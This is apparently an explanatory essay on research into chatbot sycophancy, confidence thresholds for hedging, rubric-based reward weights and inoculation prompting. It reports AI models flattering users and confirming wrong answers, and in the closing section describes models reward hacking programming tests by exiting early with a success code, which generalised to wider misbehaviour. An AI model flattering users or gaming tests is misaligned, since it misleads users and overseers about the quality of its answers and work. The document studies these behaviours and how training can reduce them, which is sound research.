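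Participants with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, and were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they did not spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, so it needs confirming. If it is real, no participant could have detected it, because it shows up only in a comparison of group averages, which a user choosing between chatbots doesn't have.

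Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style probably won't be enough to deal with sycophancy. Their experiments partly support this, because more than half of participants chose the sycophantic option when they had a real alternative.

### When someone else bears the cost

Flattery can also harm people who never chose it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied conflicts between people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

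The table shows how the responses of people who received affirmation differed from those of the others.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

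Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that affirmed them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Unlike the coffee drinker, a user who chooses flattery in a quarrel also affects someone else, who may miss out on an apology and has no say in the choice.

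The size of the harm is uncertain because none of these experiments included a neutral reply. Disapproval may have made people more apologetic than they would have been without any advice. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic with neutral advice on conflicts in another experiment with 1,099 people. One sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They measured different outcomes from the earlier experiments, but their result suggests that some of the contrast in the table comes from criticism.

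It's also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Someone who did nothing wrong may be right not to apologise, and affirming them would then be accurate. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because Reddit users had reached a clear verdict on each.

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whose side the reply took and whether it sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship. Someone who turns down a warmth setting to get more impartial advice may therefore be influenced just as much by an assistant that takes their side.

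*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) also separated agreement from compliments. In its experiment, a chatbot discussed subjects such as self-driving cars. It either adapted its position to the user's or kept a balanced one, and either complimented the user or kept to a factual tone. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, agreement without flattery increased trust, while people's attitudes remained largely unchanged.

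### The errors users don't see

The argument from choice also depends on people being able to tell flattery from honest approval. They often can when asked to look for it, as the raters in the study by Rehani and colleagues did. Without being asked, they may miss it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Users who notice that a chatbot is friendly may still miss its mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot gave correct answers to three of the questions and wrong answers to the other three. About half of the participants saw plain answers. The rest saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and an opening "Amazing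 question!" Everyone could search the web or use another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Participants' odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the plain one. For someone with a 30% chance of accepting a given wrong answer from the plain chatbot, that would mean a chance of about 47% with the warm one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the number of correct answers did not fall significantly in the same statistical model. Some of the people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer may have picked another wrong one.

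The researchers in this study had fixed the answers in advance, so the warm chatbot made no more errors than the plain one. Any effect came from how people responded to its manner. The loss of accuracy in models trained to be warm, described in the previous section, would add to any such effect.

Participants were free to check the answers, but this did not solve the problem. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more checked these sites less often. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Checking ordinary websites did not predict better results, but consulting another AI tool did. Many users therefore don't notice a likeable assistant's mistakes and can't take them into account when they rate it.

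### What people say and what they choose

Honesty does better when researchers ask people what they want from AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal situation. People wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted practical advice from both about equally.

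Defenders of choice can fairly argue against relying on surveys alone, since people like to think of themselves as wanting the truth and their behaviour may show what they value more accurately. But participants in these experiments rarely had to choose knowingly between truth and flattery. They compared conversations without being told which assistant had made mistakes or given worse advice, so they could have chosen the sycophantic one and still sincerely wanted the truth.

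In a fairer test, people would use a flattering and a candid assistant on the same questions and choose one, then see every error and omission in both sets of answers and choose again. If many switched to the candid assistant, their first choice would have been based on incomplete information. If they kept the flattering one for comfort but not for medical questions, developers would know where offering a flattering option might be acceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a related test of whether warnings or openness about an assistant's style would change what people choose.

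### Settings that people leave alone

All these experiments showed people the assistant or the choice directly. With a menu setting, users have to know it exists, find it and decide it is worth changing. Suppose 5% of users change a flattery setting and 60% of those turn it up. The developer could report that most people who changed the setting wanted more flattery, but only 3% of all users would have turned it up. The 95% who left the setting alone might like the default, dislike it without knowing they could change it, or never have thought about it.

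People may also tend to stay with the chatbot they already have. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants asked for the same chatbot again 65% of the time, although the researchers had assigned it at random. They may have liked it, but the small differences between chatbots suggest that some of the 65% reflects a general tendency not to switch.

A developer could measure users' tendency to keep default settings by randomly assigning new users different default levels of a harmless feature, such as emojis. If nearly everyone kept their starting level, the developer would learn little about their taste. If users who started at different levels moved towards similar ones, the developer could trust their choices more. The same experiment with flattery would expose some users to a fault in the assistant, so the developer would need to keep the default candid and the praise factually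 accurate.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let 60 people set a chatbot's personality themselves, using eight sliders with five positions each. One slider controlled "subservience". Participants discussed stress at work, a strange nightmare and how to lead a difficult team, and could move one slider after each message.

Users wanted different personalities for different conversations. The qualities that the researchers call engagement, serviceability and decency were popular in all of them. Subservience was not among these qualities. Comparison with the study of unlabelled chatbots suggests that the label may have mattered, because users can see what they are asking for when a slider is called "subservience", but not when they choose the chatbot that understands them best. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the label made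 the difference.

Participants valued the control and reported greater trust in the chatbot, which is a reason to offer settings for matters of taste. But moving a slider doesn't make the chatbot's facts more reliable, and users who trust it more because they adjusted it may be less likely to check what it says.

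## Hedging as a confidence threshold

A developer could offer a hedging setting for users who want a chatbot to be more careful about what it claims to know. The setting could change how often the chatbot declines to answer, how doubtful its answers sound, and whether its doubt is justified.

Take a model facing 100 questions. On 50 of them it has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 50 it has a 30% chance. If it answers everything, it should get about 60 right and 40 wrong. The three changes affect the user differently:

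- *Declining.* If the model says "I don't know" to the harder 50, the user gets 45 right answers and only 5 wrong ones, but loses 15 right answers.
- *Wording.* If the model begins all 100 answers with "I may be mistaken, but", 40 answers are still wrong and the user can't tell which.
- *Calibration.* If the model calls only the harder 50 answers guesses, 40 are still wrong, but the user knows where 35 of the mistakes are likely to be.

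The wording of a hedge is partly a matter of taste. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models rate their answers with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a range of ten percentage points. Some users might prefer such phrases and others numbers. Either would do if the model used them accurately, but doubt or confidence unrelated to the model's mistakes is a fault.

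### How rewards encourage guessing and confident wording

Many tests of language models score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing an invented fact. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess.

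Models can guess even when asked not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), reinforcement learning that scores answers only as right or wrong often makes a model's confidence less accurate and leads it to give more false answers in subjects it wasn't trained on.

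Reward models mainly distort how confidently answers are worded. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) paired identical answers, adding a high confidence score to one copy and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was one rejected in the original comparison. A policy trained on such a reward therefore gains by expressing high confidence even when it is wrong. Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models penalised correct answers that opened with a phrase of doubt, which suggests that the bias has lasted. Correcting other biases can add to this one, as when a length penalty raised a model's stated confidence.

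### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t, and the scoring makes this the best policy:

- a right answer scores 1
- "I don't know" scores 0
- a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t)

If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is:

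q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t) = (q − t) / (1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the result is positive only when q is greater than t. Below the threshold, the model does better by declining.

For example, suppose the model is 60% confident. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 on average and the model should answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and the model should decline. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

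Some exams for people already work this way, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT that Kalai and colleagues mention. Higher penalties for wrong answers favor more cautious models, so a model that has to guess the penalty can't suit every test. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold in the instructions. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every penalty level.

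The proposal concerns tests, but the same instruction could serve as a user setting. A user for whom a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good should choose:

t = k / (1 + k)

The confidence threshold is 50% if an error is as bad as a right answer is good, and 90% if an error is nine times as bad. Someone playing a quiz with no penalty for mistakes can set the threshold to zero and take the model's best guess.

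A model that isn't confident of an exact answer can give a less specific one instead of none. Kalai and colleagues say it should give the most useful response that it is confident enough about. If asked for someone's birthday, its confidence might be 20% for 30 September but 95% for autumn, so at a threshold of 90% it should answer "autumn". The vaguer answer is justified here, but a model could also meet a high threshold with claims too vague to be wrong, a style that reward models already overvalue. A developer would have to check that the answers remained useful as well as correct.

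### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get fully right, not half of all questions.

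The leading models' rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The company also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t set to 0.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of its answers right and a net score of 67, so about 12% were wrong. The table gives the corresponding figures for three other models and shows what the same answers would score with heavier penalties for wrong answers.

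| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Score at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 | At t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 4% | 54 | 46 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 30 |

The published figures are rounded, so the last column could be out by about 10 points. Even so, Argon moves from last place at t = 0.5 to first at t = 0.9, while Fable drops below zero despite answering far more questions correctly. Fable's default would be worse than no answers for someone who is badly hurt by errors and can't check for them, but someone who can easily check the answers would lose useful help because of Argon's caution. Fable would presumably do much better at the higher thresholds if a setting made it decline the questions it was least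 sure of.

Users currently don't choose their threshold, and changing another setting can move it. Carbon's rate is 4% with medium reasoning effort and 11% with high, so a user who raises the effort also gets more guesses. A new model version can also change the threshold. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

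The rate also depends on the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon's rate was 15% on the earlier version and 4% after the company revised the questions. Comparisons between models therefore make sense only within the same version.

Developers now have some incentive to reduce guessing. In its overall ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest would gain from an extra guess only if it were more than 50% confident. For a model that gets 80% right and declines the rest, the threshold is 71%. The ranking's implied threshold therefore varies with the model's ability and does not depend on how much an error harms the user.

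### Training a model to follow the threshold

A developer can train caution into a model by giving wrong answers a fixed penalty. A penalty of 1 produces a confidence threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 produces one of 75%. Each model has only one threshold, so offering users several thresholds would require a separate model for each.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model for all confidence thresholds by putting a randomly chosen threshold, t, in each prompt and using it to score the answer. The value of t had little effect on the model's behavior. The researchers then trained the model to output its confidence, p, with each answer, and a separate rule withheld the answer if p was below t.

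This second method has a neat connection to the scoring rule. Multiplying every score by 1 − t doesn't change which choice is best, and it makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states confidence p would answer at every threshold below p, so its total over all thresholds, doubled for convenience, is:

2 × ∫₀ᵖ (y − t) dt = 2py − p² = y − (p − y)²

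The last term, (p − y)², is the Brier score, a standard penalty for misjudged probabilities. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 0.6, but only 0.27 if it states 0.9, so exaggerating its confidence now lowers its reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, returned to the original idea of putting the threshold in the prompt and worked out why it had failed. The earlier training used GRPO, the method from the length-penalty experiment, which also divides each answer's lead over its group's average by the group's standard deviation. Consider four attempts at one question, of which two decline and two are wrong:

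- At t = 0.5, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1. After the adjustment they become 1, 1, −1 and −1.
- At t = 0.9, the scores are 0, 0, −9 and −9. After the adjustment they are again 1, 1, −1 and −1.

Whenever a group contains only two different scores, the division removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. If all the scores are equal, the group provides no training signal. Groups with right, wrong and declined answers preserve some of the difference in penalty size, but they were rare.

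He and colleagues therefore left out the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, and the largest penalties made training unstable. So they shrank the scores at high thresholds, slightly at first and more as training went on. All the scores at a given threshold shrank by the same factor, so the best choice between answering and declining stayed the same.

They trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then tested them on eight sets of questions. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model declined more often, from about 19% of questions to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. Out of 100 questions, this works out as follows:

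| Threshold in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 10 | 49 |

The model avoided 16 wrong answers but lost 14 right ones. On difficult competition mathematics, it also responded to much smaller threshold changes, in steps of 0.01. Raising a low threshold there removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. The training had little effect on accuracy when the model had to answer every question.

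This is research code for fairly small models, but it shows that one model can learn to follow a range of thresholds. None of ChatGPT's four characteristics is similar. A developer could add the instruction to a prompt without special training, but the birthday example suggests that a model may ignore it.

### When the model misjudges its confidence

A threshold works as intended only if the model is calibrated. Suppose a user sets it to 75%, and the model is 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. It will give those answers and score −0.6 on average, when declining would have scored zero. Because the user asked for caution, they may also check the answers less. An underconfident model withholds answers that the user would have wanted.

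The smaller model in He and colleagues' study had this problem. At a threshold of 90%, only 81% of its answers were right. For a user who loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, the total would be about 41 − 9 × 10 = −49. That is far better than −179 at the lowest threshold, but the user would still be better off without the model.

Overconfidence varies by subject, so a developer can't correct for it with a single adjustment, such as always treating a stated 80% as 60%. The next table gives results for the larger model. A shortfall is the number of percentage points by which the accuracy of the model's answers fell below the requested threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. Any threshold the model met counts as zero.

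| Questions | Right when it must answer | Shortfall after ordinary training | Shortfall after threshold training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 79% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 67% | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 47% | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27% | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 20% | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 8% | 37.2 | 36.8 |

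Difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures. The model did almost as badly on AIME as on AA-Omniscience when it had to answer every question, yet it met every threshold on AIME and missed those on AA-Omniscience by a wide margin. One likely reason is that the training data included mathematics. Another is that a model can detect when a calculation is going badly, but may produce a false fact as easily as a true one.

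The training barely changed the shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified. The thresholds averaged 45%, so a shortfall of 37 points means only a small fraction of the answers were right. A user who tested the setting on mathematics would find that it worked, then get mostly false answers about obscure facts at the same threshold.

For a confidence threshold to be useful, a model's confidence must be calibrated and also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it would answer every question at a threshold of 50% and none at 75%, so users could only turn all its answers on or off.

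These failures are at least easy to measure. A developer can ask the same questions at several thresholds and count the right, wrong and declined answers in each subject. Kalai and colleagues call a model that passes such a test *behaviorally calibrated*. The test needs only questions with known answers, whereas a test of flattery or length requires a judgement about what users ought to like. It would also show whether training on the reward had made the model overconfident.

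### Why users can reasonably choose different thresholds

A confidence threshold is more suitable as a user setting than flattery is, because errors matter more to some users than to others. A programmer who asks for a possible cause of a bug can test a suggestion in a minute, so one with only a 20% chance of being right may still be useful. A nurse who asks about a dose may have no quick way to check and would rather hear "I don't know" than a likely but uncertain figure. Both could know exactly how often the model is wrong and still choose different thresholds. The threshold is therefore a matter of taste in the sense used here, whereas many people who choose a flattering assistant might change their minds if they saw its mistakes.

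This argument applies only to the threshold. Calibration should not be adjustable, because neither the programmer nor the nurse has any reason to want a model that misjudges its own confidence. A low threshold also should not allow the model to present guesses as facts. The programmer wants to hear the 20% suggestion, but both the programmer and any colleague who receives it need to know that it is unlikely to be right. If the reward still favours confident wording, a high threshold could hide that bias by removing the worst answers, while users who chose a low threshold would get guesses in the same confident tone as everything else.

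A single number is also a crude description of what a user wants. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring treats all errors alike, though a date that is wrong by a day usually matters less than one that is wrong by a century. For long answers, a developer would also need to say whether the threshold applies to each claim or to the whole answer. If a biography contains 20 independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 12%. For a 90% chance that the whole biography is correct, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

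Users may also choose a threshold that is too low for their purposes, because they see every "I don't know" but notice only some of the wrong answers, so caution seems less worthwhile than it is. Records of how people used the setting would overstate how much they want the model to guess. A menu could reduce this problem by showing the expected results next to each level. With the figures for He and colleagues' smaller model, the lowest level would read "55 right, 26 wrong, 19 unanswered" and the highest "41 right, 10 wrong, 49 unanswered".

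## Making flattery an explicit term in training

Unlike a confidence threshold, unearned flattery makes a poor user setting, but a developer can control it explicitly during training. One way is to score flattery separately and give it its own weight in the reward. Another is to ask for flattery in the training prompts, so that the model associates flattery with being asked for it and flatters less when nobody asks.

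### A constitution turned into scores

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items. The constitution lets users ask for harsh feedback but rules out white lies. Each rubric item has a definition, a quotation from the constitution and a scoring scale. One item covers overstated certainty, and another covers help with harmful acts. Excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate items, so that a higher score always means more of one behaviour.

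Many items rarely came up in the experiments, so the researchers used only 89: those whose scores varied enough between answers, plus any they planned to adjust. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which had only five scores and none for sycophancy.

The starting weights came from three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model read the full constitution, then ranked several answers to a prompt by repeatedly picking the best of those remaining. It also scored the same answers on the 89 items. The researchers then used the Plackett-Luce formula to find the weights that best predicted its rankings. In this formula, an answer's chance of being picked next is e^reward divided by the sum of e^reward over all the remaining answers, including itself. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

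### Scoring sycophancy with the opinion removed

The first version of the sycophancy item looked for features such as praise. But good work deserves praise, and penalising it could make a model colder without making its judgement more independent. Gaebler and colleagues therefore replaced it with a comparison:

1. The model answers the original message, such as a request for feedback on a proof that the user says they dislike.
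2. A grader rewrites the message without the user's opinion but leaves the proof unchanged.
3. The model answers the new message with no memory of the old one.
4. The grader compares the substance of the two answers. It records whether the original answer moved towards what the user wanted to hear, and how far, from 0 to 4.

If the model gives the proof 5 out of 5 without the user's opinion and 3 with it, it has moved towards the user, and the answer scores 2 for sycophancy. Differences in warmth, wording and length don't count, so a kind answer can score zero. A separate item, "performative independence", covers movement away from the user's opinion, since marking a poem down because its author likes it is no more honest than marking it up.

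A single comparison is noisy, because a model can give different ratings to the same proof by chance. The method relies on these differences averaging out over many comparisons.

### A weight with the wrong sign

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS. The positive weight means that Gemma tended to rank sycophantic answers higher than their other scores would predict, even though its prompt included a constitution that discourages sycophancy.

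An ordinary reward model could have the same preference for sycophancy, but a developer would have to design a test to find it, whereas here it appears in a list of weights. A positive weight is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that sycophancy itself affected the rankings. The researchers estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings per model, and one item's effect can be attributed to a related item.

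Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty:

new reward = old reward − λ × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ is the standard deviation of the old reward among the candidate answers. Suppose σ is 1, a flattering answer has a reward of 3.0 and a sycophancy score of 2, and a candid answer has a reward of 2.6 and a sycophancy score of 0. With no penalty, the flattering answer ranks first. When λ is 0.5, the penalty lowers the flattering answer's reward to 2.0, so the candid answer ranks first with 2.6.

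The researchers prepared candidate answers with ratings from 1 to 5 for each of 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions. For each text, they selected the candidate with the highest reward, and they fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. They then had the model rate new texts twice, once for a user who liked the text and once for a user who disliked it. If the model ignored these opinions, the two ratings would be equal on average.

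The penalty substantially reduced the gap in all three models. The gap also shrank for written arguments, a kind of text absent from the training data. At the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models used for comparison. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes gives sycophantic answers low sycophancy scores, which even a very large penalty can't correct.

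Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following did not consistently fall as the penalty rose. But when other researchers penalised length, their models' stated confidence increased. The researchers here did not test for this, so the flattery penalty could have shifted the bias to stated confidence without their noticing. The rating gap is also weak evidence of whether a model would correct a user's factual mistake.

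### Fixing the signs in advance

Adding a penalty by hand works only if someone notices the bad weight. So Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings still determine the size of each weight. This version gave similar results.

For Gemma, the constraint would probably set the sycophancy weight to zero. That would remove the reward for sycophancy without penalizing it, so a developer who wanted a penalty would still have to choose one.

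Under the constraint, a developer must also say which behaviours are faults. The researchers left the signs free for only two items, which measure how well an answer argues the liberal and the conservative side. For everything else, they decided beforehand which direction was better. If a company published such a list, outsiders could see which behaviours it treats as faults and which as matters of taste, and check whether any fault had a positive weight.

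A rubric can also block a bias that nobody has noticed. In another experiment, the researchers altered preferences about job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned this bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, while the rubric reward passed on very little. The relevant rubric item measures whether an answer changes with the person's gender, but not which gender benefits, so the reward cannot directly favour stereotypes. The sycophancy item does have a direction, so biased rankings can give it the wrong sign.

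### The political and helpfulness dials

Gaebler and colleagues used the same method to adjust political lean. They wrote 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics, then raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, or did the reverse. All three models moved in the intended direction, including on seven topics held out of training. The resulting range was about as wide as the range among existing models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing range.

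People who set a political dial to the views they already hold would get answers that agree with them, much as they would from a sycophantic model, except that they would have asked for the slant. This is a drawback of making political slant a user setting, even though well-informed people's disagreement about politics is a reason to offer one.

The helpfulness dial raised the weights on four items, including "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "engagement with the user's final goals". The researchers tested it on harmful requests for which people had judged the more helpful of two answers to be less safe. As the weights rose, the models' answers became more helpful and more harmful. The same happened with kinds of harmful request kept out of training.

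The weights on harm stayed the same throughout, but a larger reward for helpfulness can outweigh a fixed penalty. Suppose a refusal scores 0, while a full answer earns 2 points for helpfulness and loses 3 for harm. The full answer totals -1, so the refusal scores higher. If the developer doubles the helpfulness weight, the full answer earns 4 points and still loses 3, so its total rises to 1, above the refusal's score.

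The researchers chose requests on which the two aims conflict, so the experiment doesn't show that more helpful answers are more harmful in general. The dial might do no harm on questions about cooking or grammar. But the experiment does show that a label can mislead users. All four items describe good qualities, and someone who turned up "treating the user as an intelligent adult" would have no reason to expect more help with dangerous requests.

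The two settings were largely independent. Changing the political lean had little effect on harm. However, raising helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially the versions of Gemma trained to be strongly conservative.

These controls are for developers, because each setting requires its own fine-tuning. The researchers released 445 adapters, small sets of extra weights for the original models. A company could let users switch between a few of them, but it would have to test each one. The experiments only involved choosing among prepared answers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could find high-scoring answers that exploit the grader's errors or behaviours the rubric leaves out.

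### Asking for the unwanted trait

A developer who can't correct the reward or the training answers can change the prompts instead. Two groups tested this idea in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. To teach the model the capitals but not the Spanish, a developer adds "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, trains the model as usual, and leaves the sentence out afterwards. GPT-4.1 trained this way answered in English and often used capitals.

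They suggest that the added sentence makes the Spanish less surprising. Training raises the probability of each example answer, and the loss it tries to reduce is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish with an ordinary prompt and a 99% chance with the added sentence:

- ordinary prompt: −ln(0.01) = 4.6
- with the added sentence: −ln(0.99) = 0.01

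With the ordinary prompt, training can reduce the loss a lot by making the model more inclined to use Spanish. The added sentence removes almost all of that gain, but the capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns to use them.

Several tests support this account. Prompts that described the unwanted trait worked, while a similarly worded prompt that left it out did not. The researchers also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a much weaker effect.

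Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can make a learned trait depend on that prompt. The trait then weakens when the prompt is absent, and wanted traits can weaken too. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, for example, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less. But *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that prompts describing the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts, so the prompt's content also matters.

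The training resembles SteerLM's, which also attaches a description to each answer. SteerLM's developers expect users to ask later for answers that fit these descriptions, while developers who use inoculation hope that nobody will ask for the behavior described.

### Less agreement, but hardly any correction

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on sycophancy. In the training data, a user always proposes a correct answer to a problem about greatest common divisors, and the model praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the solution. Gemma 2B, a small model, learned from this data to confirm wrong answers too.

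Most instructions that told the model to treat the user's answer as correct reduced this sycophancy, both on these problems and on other tasks. They also usually made the model slightly less accurate on problems where the user proposed no answer. The exact wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

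Instructions to praise the user reduced how much the model praised people, but they mostly did not reduce its agreement with wrong answers, and some increased it. This fits other evidence that agreement and flattery are separate, so a developer has to name the one they want to reduce.

Wichers and colleagues measured how often the model confirmed a wrong answer. That rate can fall even if the model never tells the user what is wrong. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, also presented at ICML 2026, rebuilt the test to stop models from relying on shortcuts and tried 16 inoculation prompts in two positions. Placing the prompt after the user's message worked best, reducing agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average and by 55.3 points in the best case.

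However, the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. In the rest, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided committing to one, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer. A developer who tracked only agreement would have seen a large improvement, even though the models almost never told users the right answer.

One likely reason is that inoculation can only keep a model from learning something in the training data. If the data contains no examples of a model correcting a user, as in Wichers and colleagues' original version, keeping the model from learning to agree doesn't teach it to correct anyone. To teach that, a developer would need examples of good corrections or a reward for them.

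### Permission to cheat

The best-known use of inoculation concerns cheating on programming tasks. A model can pass a badly designed test without solving the problem, for instance by ending the test program early with a code that signals success. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned such tricks through reinforcement learning in the company's own training environments. According to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

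Anthropic then changed the prompt to say that exploiting the tests was allowed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. The tests still rewarded the exploit, but the permission changed what else the model learned from using it. A model that uses a permitted exploit is following its instructions, so it may be less likely to learn to break rules generally.

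However, someone who had worked on the project commented on the forum post *Inoculation prompting* that matching the instructions to the reward was the original theory but probably not why the method works. The commenter thought the prompt has to push the model to behave worse than the training data, so there is no need for training to make it worse. If so, merely permitting a fault could be less effective than asking for it.

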